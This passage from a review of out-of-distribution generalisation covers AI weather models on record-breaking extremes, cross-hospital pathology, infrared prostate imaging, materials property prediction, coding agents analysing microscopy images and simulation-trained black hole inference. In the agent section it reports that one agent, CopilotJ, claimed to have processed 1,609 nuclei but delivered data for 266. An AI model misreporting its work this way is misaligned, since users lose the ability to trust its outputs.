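where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f a number that depends on latitude. The storms in ERA5 obey this, but within about 200 km of the centre none of the forecasts did. The networks trained on all the data were no more consistent than those trained without strong cyclones, yet they forecast intensity far better. A violation of this balance therefore does not explain the failure.

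These experiments cover one model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but they did not test this.

### Extrapolation and translocation

A second study, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two ways a model might forecast an event stronger than any in a region's history. It could learn from weaker events of the same type, which is extrapolation, or from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics, which is translocation. The cyclone experiments showed some translocation but hardly any extrapolation.

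One example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value from 1979 to 2021 was 33 mm. (Single rain gauges recorded far more. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, gives a national record of 259.5 mm in 24 hours.) The AI model GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, got the timing right, but its five-day forecast peaked at only about 25 mm.

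The storm's humidity and northward wind together carried more moisture north than had been seen before around Dubai, although neither was unprecedented there on its own. Elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, the training data contained many storms of the same type with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

Sun and colleagues infer that GraphCast succeeded through translocation, meaning that it learned from similar storms in other regions. They show that its rainfall forecast for Dubai responds to small changes in the input as far away as the eastern Pacific, but this is weak evidence because a forecast can depend on distant weather even if the network didn't learn from distant storms. A direct test would require removing the similar storms from the training data and retraining GraphCast, which they judged too expensive. The cyclone experiments make translocation the more plausible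 explanation, but they used a different model.

GraphCast also underestimated events that required no extrapolation. For five storms outside the tropics with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included stronger storms. Much of this shortfall probably comes from smoothing. Small, intense areas of rain are hard to place several days ahead, and a forecast that slightly misplaces one is penalised twice, for predicting rain where none fell and for missing the rain that did. Spreading the rain out reduces the penalty. Smoothing has less benefit one day ahead, and FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai reached 44 mm, above the local training maximum. A forecast that is too weak therefore doesn't by itself show that a model cannot extrapolate.

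### Single-value forecasts of record-breaking weather

The largest test of natural records appeared in April 2026, when Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. Zhang and colleagues looked for places where the weather in 2018 or 2020 broke the local record from the training period. For 2020 alone they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, each for one grid point at one time.

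Three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) mostly outperformed HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, across all weather, but HRES was better for record-breaking events at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors were larger when an event broke the previous record by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the models' limited ability to extrapolate.

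The way these AI models are trained offers another explanation. A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and, given today's weather, next Tuesday has a 10% chance of reaching 43 °C and a 90% chance of reaching 38 °C. The average is 38.5 °C, so a perfect model of this kind would never forecast a record in these conditions, and its forecast would be 4.5 degrees too low whenever the record was broken. If the hot outcome were 45 °C instead, the average would be 38.7 °C and the forecast would be 6.3 degrees too low. Even a perfect model's errors would therefore grow with the margin by which the record is broken.

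But averaging does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it gives one possible outcome. If that outcome were a random draw from the same two possibilities, its mean squared error on the 43 °C days would be 22.5, compared with 20.25 for the average. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to forecast extremes more often, or a favourable choice of reference data.

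Physics-based models seem unlikely to have better information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical adjustment to every model's output before scoring it, which removes consistent overestimates or underestimates. After that, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative on extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at thresholds that correspond to records. Because the adjustment uses the same data as the evaluation, the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain, which may be more than a forecaster could extract in advance.

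There is good evidence for the second possibility. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that HRES forecasts records much more often than the AI models do. This is an advantage when only record days count, because false alarms on other days are ignored. In the example, a forecaster who said 43 °C every day would get a perfect score. When the evaluation penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, the AI models generally score better.

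The results also depend on the reference data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against its own starting state, known as the operational analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors regardless of the reference, so part of the original finding still holds.

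In individual events, AI models can also forecast where an extreme will occur better than how strong it will be. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 and lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models forecast the front's timing and position better than the operational physical models did, but they did not reproduce the extreme contrast across it.

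### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the different ways the weather could develop. Some train by learning to turn random noise into realistic weather maps. Others minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for an ensemble is

CRPS = average of |x_j − y| − ½ · average of |x_j − x_l|,

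where y is what happened and x_j and x_l are members of the ensemble. The first term measures how far the members are from the outcome. The second gives credit for differences between members, so putting all of them at the average is no longer the best strategy. In the earlier example, an ensemble with a tenth of its members at 43 °C and the rest at 38 °C scores 0.45 on average (lower is better), while the single value of 38.5 °C scores 0.9.

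Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such AI models with ECMWF's 50-member physical ensemble. They used land temperatures and winds in 2022 and defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month from 1979 to 2021. Their main score is the part of the CRPS that concerns values beyond the record. It covers all days, so it penalises both missed records and false alarms.

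Measured against ERA5, the AI models' errors in two-day forecasts were 18% to 34% smaller than the physical ensemble's for heat and 34% to 41% smaller for cold. In ten-day forecasts, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. In two-day wind forecasts, three models were 16% to 19% better than the ensemble and the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also measured how far each event went beyond the old record,

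depth = (new value − old record) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of that month's highest value from year to year. For heat more than two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI advantage two days ahead rose to between 55% and 62%. This sounds like excellent extrapolation, but only 28 observations went that far, and some may belong to the same heat wave. The physical ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained mainly by giving fewer false alarms. On the 28 observations themselves, the error of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 18% larger than the physical ensemble's. The evidence for cold is better. On 203 observations more than two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 had about half the physical ensemble's error.

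Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, also studied 2022, using a finer grid and forecasts up to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, treating the operational analysis as the truth. They used the Brier score to evaluate each model's probability p that a record would be broken. The score is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physical ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%.

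They also counted the records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble, meaning that the forecast had missed the possibility altogether.

| Forecast | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| Physical ensemble with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

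In the second row, a simple correction fitted to the physical ensemble's past errors removed most of the ensemble's complete misses. Much of the AI models' advantage on that measure therefore comes from a realistic spread of outcomes and need not reflect better modelling of extreme heat. The correction did not close the gap in the Brier score.

The results also depended on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Judged against ERA5, the physical ensemble predicted records better than the AI models three days ahead, but not at some other lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On these, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. The station results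 are the strongest support for their conclusion because neither AI model trained directly on the station measurements, although both analyses use them.

### Where cyclones go and how strong they become

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they used versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they used an operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. ECMWF's physical ensemble was the baseline throughout.

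The researchers scored each forecast of a storm's path by turning the positions in the ensemble into a map of probability density and looking up the value at the storm's actual position. Among storms that enough ensemble members had reproduced, GenCast beat the physical ensemble on 68% of 106 storms in the earlier period, and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%. In 2025, FGN beat the physical ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast on 78%.

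Cyclone strength was harder to predict. FGN and GenCast made the peak winds too weak at short and medium ranges, while the physical ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Some of this weakness may come from the labels, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds and the AI models' storms resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on the operational analysis. The models still reproduced the tendency of winds to strengthen as pressure falls. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis.

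This is good evidence about rare and dangerous storms, but the training sets included decades of strong cyclones, so it does not show how the models would forecast a cyclone stronger than any they had trained on.

### Generating storms beyond the training record

StormGen, a model that generates hourly rainfall maps, was tested on storms more extreme than those in its training set. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained it on a decade of rainfall in southeast Texas (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*). For one experiment, they ranked storms by their combination of duration and peak rainfall and withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. They then gave StormGen the beginning of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations.

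For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of StormGen's continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This share varied between storms but did not fall systematically with severity. For Harvey, Tsao and colleagues gave StormGen a single hour of rain. Over the next 24 hours, the median continuation brought 268 mm to two watersheds near Houston, and one in ten brought more than about 460 mm. The reference value was 168 mm, so StormGen went well beyond its training data but typically made the storm too wet.

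This contrasts with FourCastNet's failure on Category 5 cyclones, but StormGen had an easier task. It was instructed to generate a storm of an extreme type, though it was not given the storm's actual duration or intensity. FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme without being told. The test also included only storms known to be severe, so it could not measure how often StormGen would produce a false alarm from an ordinary beginning. And because Tsao and colleagues withheld combinations of duration and peak intensity, some withheld storms may have had a duration or a peak that also occurred in training.

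Generating a plausible extreme storm is also easier than estimating how often one should occur. Tsao and colleagues say that StormGen's output needs correction before anyone uses it to estimate frequencies. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) compared the frequency of heat waves in an AI model with their frequency in a simplified physical climate model, which they could run long enough to count even very rare heat waves. They trained the AI model on 100 years of weather from the physical model. In 50,000 simulated summers, the AI model got the frequency wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. Such events should appear about ten times in the training data, so extrapolation was not the only problem.

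The same AI model was still useful for finding rare events. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 physical simulations and repeatedly used short AI forecasts to decide which to copy and which to stop, tracking how this changed the probabilities. They obtained accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The physical model generated the extremes, so the AI model was needed only to rank which simulations were heading towards one.

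### Why the results differ

The criticisms of the record-breaking comparison do not apply to the cyclone experiment. FourCastNet also gives single values and underestimates strong storms, but Sun and colleagues compared networks that had the same design, loss, test storms and reference data and differed only in their training sets. Averaging and selective scoring affected all the networks, so they cannot explain why those trained without strong cyclones did so much worse.

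The success of probabilistic models on local records is consistent with this result, because a global model may have trained on similar values from elsewhere. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 would be unremarkable in southern Spain. Wessel and colleagues found that in the last day and a half before the peak, every member of the physical ensemble was too cool for London, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. The AI models could have learned about such heat from warmer places.

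Both studies also define records separately for each month, so an unusually mild January day can count as a heat record even though the same place is hotter every summer. Wessel and colleagues took their records from 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Its training data may therefore have included temperatures as extreme as some of the 2022 records, even for the same place and month.

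Natural records also tend to be broken by small margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 5,129 heat records in ERA5 for 2022, of which 28 (about 0.5%) exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations. Removing all strong cyclones from the training data creates a much wider gap. To forecast a Category 5 storm, the network had to extrapolate at least 18 hPa past the training limit, with no tropical examples in between. Removing events is a better test of whether a model can extrapolate, though evaluating it on natural records gives better evidence of how useful it will be next year.

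Probabilistic training can stop a model from averaging away an extreme outcome to which it has learned to give some probability. This does not show that such training also helps a model assign a sensible probability to an event stronger than all its training examples, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a limit there. StormGen's results suggest that a probabilistic model can go beyond its training range when it is directed to produce an extreme storm. A more direct test would repeat the cyclone experiment with a global ensemble model, after removing strong cyclones in every ocean from the training data.

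Even success in that test would be little evidence that a model can forecast new kinds of phenomena. The networks in the cyclone experiment could learn from strong tropical cyclones in another ocean but not from equally deep storms with different dynamics. Translocation therefore seems to need training examples with similar dynamics, and a new kind of phenomenon may have none.

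## Tests on real images from new laboratories and instruments

Scientific images often come from many laboratories, each with its own instruments and methods. A network that works on images from one laboratory may fail on images from another, even if they show the same kinds of objects. Researchers measure this by training a network on images from some laboratories and testing it on images from one that was left out of training.

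The difficulty of such a test depends on how the researchers divide the data. If they cut tissue slides into small patches and assign the patches at random, neighbouring patches from one slide end up in both the training set and the test set. (Satellite maps have the same problem, because neighbouring pixels are alike.) Assigning each patient to only one set removes this overlap, but the test patients still share the training patients' scanner, stains and annotators. Testing on a site left out of training changes all of these.

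A test on images from a new laboratory can show that a model's accuracy fell but not why, because the conditions that differ between laboratories all change at once. In a simulation, researchers can change one condition at a time. Finding the cause after a laboratory test takes further experiments.

### Tumour detection at a new hospital

Camelyon17, a standard test of this kind, began as a competition to determine from lymph node slides whether a patient's breast cancer had spread (Bándi et al., 2019). Koh et al. (2021) included it in WILDS, a collection of datasets whose training and test data come from different sources. In the WILDS version, a network classifies patches of 96 × 96 pixels as tumour or normal tissue. The patches come from five hospitals. All of them stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink, but their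 staining protocols differ.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a common type of image network on 60,000 patches from three of the hospitals. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a random normal patch. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The network's AUC was 0.998 on new patches from the same three hospitals and 0.754 on 20,000 patches from a fourth hospital.

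These figures are averages over five networks that differed only in their random seeds. The five performed almost equally well at the training hospitals, but at the new hospital their AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.059. As with the two crystal networks of Dan and colleagues, it was impossible to tell from in-distribution scores which network would do better elsewhere.

Most of the drop turned out to come from colour. By the Beer–Lambert law, the light that a dye absorbs depends on the amount of dye in a way that becomes linear after taking logarithms. At each pixel,

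OD = W·C,

where OD, the optical density, is minus the logarithm of the fraction of red, green and blue light that passes through the tissue. W contains the colours of the two dyes and C the amount of each. Stain correction estimates W separately for every image, then redraws the image with the dye colours of one reference patch from the training set. It needs no labels or statistics from the new hospital.

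Before correction, the average colour of the new hospital's patches was 3.0 standard deviations from the centre of the training patches, and 29% of the new patches fell inside the region of colours that contained 95% of the training patches. After correction, the distance was 0.4 standard deviations and 95% of the new patches fell inside that region. The correction moved images into the training set's coverage, much as the sine and cosine inputs did for points beyond the training window.

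Aguilar and colleagues compared stain correction with three other treatments of the images.

| Treatment of the images | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, new hospital | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.754 | 68% |
| Stain correction | 0.996 | 0.984 | 94% |
| Each colour channel standardised within each image | 0.997 | 0.987 | 94% |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.995 | 0.969 | 91% |
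| One fixed colour change applied to every image | 0.998 | 0.631 | 58% |

Standardising the red, green and blue channels worked as well as stain correction, so modelling the physics of the dyes was evidently not essential. Both methods adjust each image according to its own colours, which makes the colours of images from different hospitals more similar, whereas applying the same fixed change to every image leaves them as different as before. Random colour changes instead widen the range of colours in the training set until it includes colours close to those of the new hospital.

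Adjusting the colours may also discard useful information, since a patch crowded with nuclei really is bluer than average. Stain correction lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.5% to 97.6%. This loss is small compared with the gain of 26 percentage points at the new hospital, but a user working only with images from the training hospitals would get slightly better accuracy without the correction.

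This is a clear but narrow success in generalising to out-of-distribution images. The twenty thousand patches come from one hospital, so they measure performance there precisely but give little information about how much other hospitals vary. The experiment also shows that the new hospital's tumours looked much like those in the training set once the colours matched, but correcting the stain would not help a network recognise a disease missing from its training set.

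### Average losses in medical imaging

Scans from a single hospital may be unusually easy or hard to classify. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results of a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that combined 39 studies with 11,558 patients. The studies tested whether radiomics models could use MRI scans to distinguish glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from metastases, which spread there from elsewhere in the body. Radiomics models calculate numerical measurements of a tumour's shape, brightness and texture, and use them to classify the tumour.

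In tests at the original centres, the models identified an average of 88.9% of cases of the target disease (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 83.0% of other cases (specificity). At independent centres, the averages were 83.8% and 80.7%. The models therefore missed about 16 in 100 cases of the disease at independent centres instead of 11, an increase of nearly half, but their performance fell much less than that of the uncorrected Camelyon17 networks.

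Yesil attributes the loss to differences in scanners and imaging protocols. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the averages alone how much of the loss is due to differences in the patients instead. Studies that include an external test may also differ from those that don't, so the gap between the averages may not be what a typical model would lose on moving to a new hospital. The review also found serious methodological flaws in the published studies.

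The task became harder when models also had to recognise lymphoma of the central nervous system. They identified 70.6% of metastases, 75.0% of lymphomas and 84.4% of glioblastomas. A two-class model's test results do not reflect this difficulty because its test set contains no lymphomas, but in a clinic it would label every lymphoma as a metastasis or a glioblastoma.

### How shortcuts pass ordinary tests

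A network can do well at its original sites without recognising the phenomenon it is meant to detect. Suppose that hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of patches, and that 90% of those from A show tumour but only 10% of those from B do. A network that recognised only each hospital's shade of pink could be right 90% of the time. It would do equally well on held-out patches from A and B, where the same shortcut works, but the shade of pink would not help it identify tumours at hospital C.

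Networks tend to learn simple predictive features before complicated ones. This tendency, known as simplicity bias, is one explanation for why very large networks generalise instead of just fitting noise. It also makes networks prone to shortcuts, which are often simpler than the features researchers want them to learn. In everyday photographs, for example, a network can identify a fire engine by its red paint and a cow by the grass around it.

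Once a model can classify most training images correctly using a simple feature, the loss is low, and a more complicated feature can reduce it only a little further. Learning can then stall, even when the simple feature is a real property of the object. A study of infrared images provides detailed evidence of this.

### Infrared images of prostate tissue

An infrared microscope measures how strongly each point of a specimen absorbs light at several infrared wavelengths. Proteins, fats and nucleic acids absorb at different wavelengths, so the image contains chemical information that ordinary stained slides lack. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 sections of prostate tissue from 14 patients. The researchers imaged each section at ten infrared wavelengths, then stained it with haematoxylin and eosin and photographed it, so that each of 9,639 image tiles existed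 in both infrared and stained versions.

One network was trained to detect tumour on the infrared tiles, and another of the same design on the stained tiles. The data were split at random 15 times, each time with about 70% of the patients in the training set and the rest in the test set. Average test accuracy was 83.9% for stained images (AUC 0.908) and 76.4% for infrared ones (AUC 0.830). Without the stained images for comparison, the problem might have been missed, because 76.4% could have seemed a reasonable result for a difficult task.

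The infrared images contained enough information for a better result. Oh and colleagues trained another network to turn an infrared tile into an imitation of the stained one. A tumour detector trained on these imitations reached 83.2%, almost the same as with real stained images. Any specimen-specific detail in an imitation must come from the infrared image. However, the translating network had learned from pairs of infrared and stained images, so this approach also used training data that the plain infrared network lacked.

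The evidence that infrared images contain more information than stained ones is less direct. Translation from infrared to stained images was more accurate than the reverse. That fits the claim, but the difference may also arise because ten channels are harder to predict than three. About 6% of test tiles were classified correctly only by the infrared networks, which suggests that infrared images contain some useful information that stained images lack.

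To find out what the infrared network had learned, Oh and colleagues removed spatial detail from the tiles and retrained the networks. In the extreme case, they gave every pixel in a tile that tile's average spectrum. The networks for stained images lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy, while the infrared networks lost less than 0.5. The retrained infrared networks also gave the same answer as those trained on full infrared images for 84% of tiles. The original infrared network was thus doing little more than classifying each tile by its average spectrum.

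| Infrared images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| One average spectrum per tile | 82.6% | 76.0% |

Adding spatial detail to the average spectrum raised accuracy by 5 points on the training patients but by only 0.4 on new ones. The average spectrum reflects the tissue's chemistry and works about as well on new patients without the extra detail, so it is not itself a shortcut. The shortcuts are probably among the spatial features that the network added to fit the remaining training tiles. In line with this, removing the 5% of training tiles that were hardest to learn raised the infrared networks' test accuracy by 2.4 points.

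Oh and colleagues also trained networks on one infrared wavelength at a time. The more useful a wavelength was without any spatial detail, the less the network relied on fine detail in the image. This supports their explanation that a network learns little about shapes when the spectrum is informative. Compressing the ten wavelengths into three channels lowered accuracy further, to between 68.5% and 74.3%, so the number of channels was not the main cause.

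The weakness matters most for small tumours. If a tumour fills only a small part of a tile, the surrounding tissue dominates the average spectrum. The infrared networks were considerably worse than the others at detecting such tumours. A hospital with many early cancers could therefore get worse results than the overall accuracy suggests, even if it used the same microscope.

Oh and colleagues got modest gains from general methods that vary the colours, give more weight to difficult examples, suppress simple features or use newer network designs. The best of these, which trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, reached 80.4%. Many of these methods are designed for cases where the simple feature is misleading, but here it was useful, and suppressing it also removed valuable information. Combining the infrared images with their stained imitations reached 84.7%.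 That is slightly above the result for real stained images, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty.

The study had only 14 patients, so its 15 divisions of the data reuse the same few people, and the test patients came from the same medical centre as the training patients. Experts also based the labels on the stained images, which may have favoured networks trained on those images. Oh and colleagues cite work by O'Leary and colleagues in which spatial context did improve infrared networks that classify each pixel instead of each tile. They suggest that the much larger number of labels in that study left less room for features that fit only the training set.

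### Materials with unseen elements or symmetries

Holding out a group of cases does not guarantee a hard test, because the rest of the data may contain close equivalents. Li, Rubungo and colleagues examined this in over 700 tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024). The models used a crystal's composition and structure, not images, to predict its properties, mainly its formation energy, the energy gained or lost when the material forms from its elements. The labels came from quantum-mechanical calculations in three databases, the largest with about a million entries.

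For each test, Li and colleagues removed one group of materials from the training set and used it as the test set. A group might be every material that contains magnesium, every material with an element from one row of the periodic table, or every crystal with a particular symmetry. They scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the correct value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the correct values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

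Most of the tests proved easy. In one database, a neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. When Li and colleagues left out crystal symmetries instead, the network scored at least 0.95 on every symmetry group of the most detailed type. Even with only about 1,200 structures made from the six metals from chromium to copper, the tree method scored 0.87 to 0.93 on whichever metal was left out, compared with 0.93 in an ordinary test.

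The models could do this because their inputs described each element by properties such as its electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons) and its position in the periodic table, so a missing element lay between similar elements in the training data. A language model that received the crystal descriptions as text did worst of the five models on most of the missing elements, although it did well in ordinary tests. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated element names as unrelated words.

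To check coverage, they compressed each model's description of the materials into a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training data surrounded each test material. When magnesium was missing from training, 76% of the magnesium compounds still lay in well-covered regions. After training on materials with fewer elements, 92% of those with five or more also lay in well-covered regions. Earlier work had presented this second test as evidence of an emergent ability. In the terms used for image models, most of these test materials are new combinations of parts that the training set covers well.

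When oxygen was missing from training, however, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside the region covered by the training data, and the network's R² on them was close to 0. On the remaining oxygen compounds it was above 0.9. Hydrogen and fluorine were also difficult. Li and colleagues traced the errors for these elements mainly to their chemistry, because the relationship between composition and energy that holds for other elements does not hold for them.

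More training data did not solve these cases and sometimes made them worse. In the smaller of two databases, the error on fluorine compounds rose as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 materials. In the larger one, the error on hydrogen compounds grew about fivefold as the training set increased from 10,000 to a million materials, while errors on familiar types of material kept falling. Longer training had a similar effect. For one model trained without fluorine, the error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose.

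This is the opposite of what Adcock and colleagues found for smooth functions, probably because hydrogen does not follow the pattern of other elements, so a model that fits that pattern more closely can make larger errors on hydrogen. The errors were at least partly systematic. The network predicted energies that were too high for hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions correlated with the correct values at 0.7 and 0.9, so it could still help to rank candidates.

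The coverage measure depends on a threshold that Li and colleagues chose and on a map that distorts distances, and the models still made large errors on some materials in dense regions. It is unclear how far the results apply to images. Chemists already know which properties make two elements alike and gave them to most of these models, but an image network has to learn from pixels which properties make two objects alike.

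### Whether knowledge from text helps

General-purpose models might use knowledge from text to make up for gaps in the labelled images. A textbook may explain what a grain boundary is and how it looks under an electron microscope. A model trained on that textbook could then recognise one without labelled examples, and might also identify which measurement to make. Written descriptions improved species identification in *BioCAP*, so text can help in some cases.

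Scientists now often use such models as agents, which plan an analysis, write and run code, and inspect the results. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 tasks from published biological studies. For each task, the agent received the raw microscope images and a biologist's request, for example to count cells or track dividing bacteria. It could use any software but could not look up the original paper. A program scored its output files from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the reference results. Each agent attempted every task three times.

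Pan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ran the models in different agent programs, and the choice of program affected the results about as much as the choice of model did.

| Agent program | Model | All tasks | 2D and time-lapse tasks | 3D tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
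| DeepSeek Harness | Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek Harness | Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek Harness | GLM-5.1 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

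(The averages for GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code and Codex leave out one task on the virus that causes COVID-19, which a safety filter blocked.)

The agents did well on many routine tasks and could also do some harder ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.97 at tracking bacteria through an 800-frame recording and 0.84 at outlining cells in three-dimensional images of zebrafish. But no combination of model and program scored above 0.25 at measuring how nuclear pores assemble, or above 0.10 at counting small protein clusters in three dimensions. Agents built specifically for biology did no better overall than general coding agents.

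A lack of written knowledge does not seem to explain the low scores. Pan and colleagues gave two of the models an expert's detailed protocol, with suggested methods and settings, and their average scores rose by 0.01 or less. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. With the protocol, DeepSeek V4-Flash improved from 0.32 to 0.94 at tracking bacteria but fell from 0.83 to 0.42 at counting cells. Some of this may be chance, because three attempts by the same agent at the same task differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of cases.

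Sina's *AI能自己做显微镜图像分析了吗？* (2026) describes two failed attempts by AI agents to count protein clusters in microscope images. Codex chose a sensible, standard procedure and ranked the experimental conditions correctly, but its counts were about 30 times too low. Its detection threshold was so strict that it found isolated droplets and missed the dense clusters, and Codex never checked the threshold against the images. CopilotJ reported processing 1,609 cell nuclei but delivered data for 266, and it ranked the conditions in reverse order.

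Users could not easily have spotted such failures by judging the methods, checks and documentation. Pan and colleagues had another model grade these for each attempt, and the grades had a correlation of only 0.29 with the accuracy of the results, or 0.09 without the attempts that scored almost nothing. When a cell biologist graded 20 attempts, the correlation was −0.03. Good documentation makes an analysis easier to check, but on this evidence it is not a sign that the answer is right.

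These results cannot show whether general-purpose models generalise to images outside their training distribution. The 16 studies were already public, so the models may have trained on the papers or on similar images. Agents could also download specialised networks to find cells, and any that did were still limited by those networks' training sets. Models released since September 2026 may score higher. Each task has a published answer, so none involves a phenomenon unknown to science, for which a model would have neither labelled images nor a written description.

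## A case study of black hole measurements by networks trained on simulations

Astronomers have made close-up images of two black holes but do not know for certain how fast either one spins, so they cannot use real examples to train a network to measure spin. They can instead simulate black holes, label each simulated observation with the settings that produced it, train a network on these observations, and apply it to real data. The accuracy of its measurements then depends on how well the simulations represent real black holes.

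In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope*, a series of three papers, Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025) used networks trained on simulations to measure Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, and M87*, the one in the galaxy Messier 87. These are the main targets of the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a group of radio telescopes around the world that observe together. MPCDF's *Self-learning neural network cracks iconic black holes*, a notice from the Max Planck computing centre where the networks were trained, reports the result that drew most attention, that Sagittarius A* is spinning "at near top speed".

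Spin here means

a = cJ/(GM²),

where J is the black hole's angular momentum, M its mass, c the speed of light and G the gravitational constant. It ranges from 0 for a black hole that does not rotate to 1 for the fastest possible rotation. A minus sign means that the black hole and the gas around it rotate in opposite directions.

### The data and the simulation library

The networks did not receive images. Each pair of EHT telescopes measures a complex number called a visibility,

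V(u) = ∫ I(x) · exp(2πi u·x) d²x,

where I(x) is the brightness at point x on the sky and u is the separation of the two telescopes, projected towards the source and measured in wavelengths. Visibilities for every possible u would determine the image completely. The EHT had only eight telescopes in 2017, so many different images fit its data, and making one requires extra assumptions. Janssen and colleagues avoided this step by training directly on visibilities, including their polarisation (the direction in which the radio waves vibrate).

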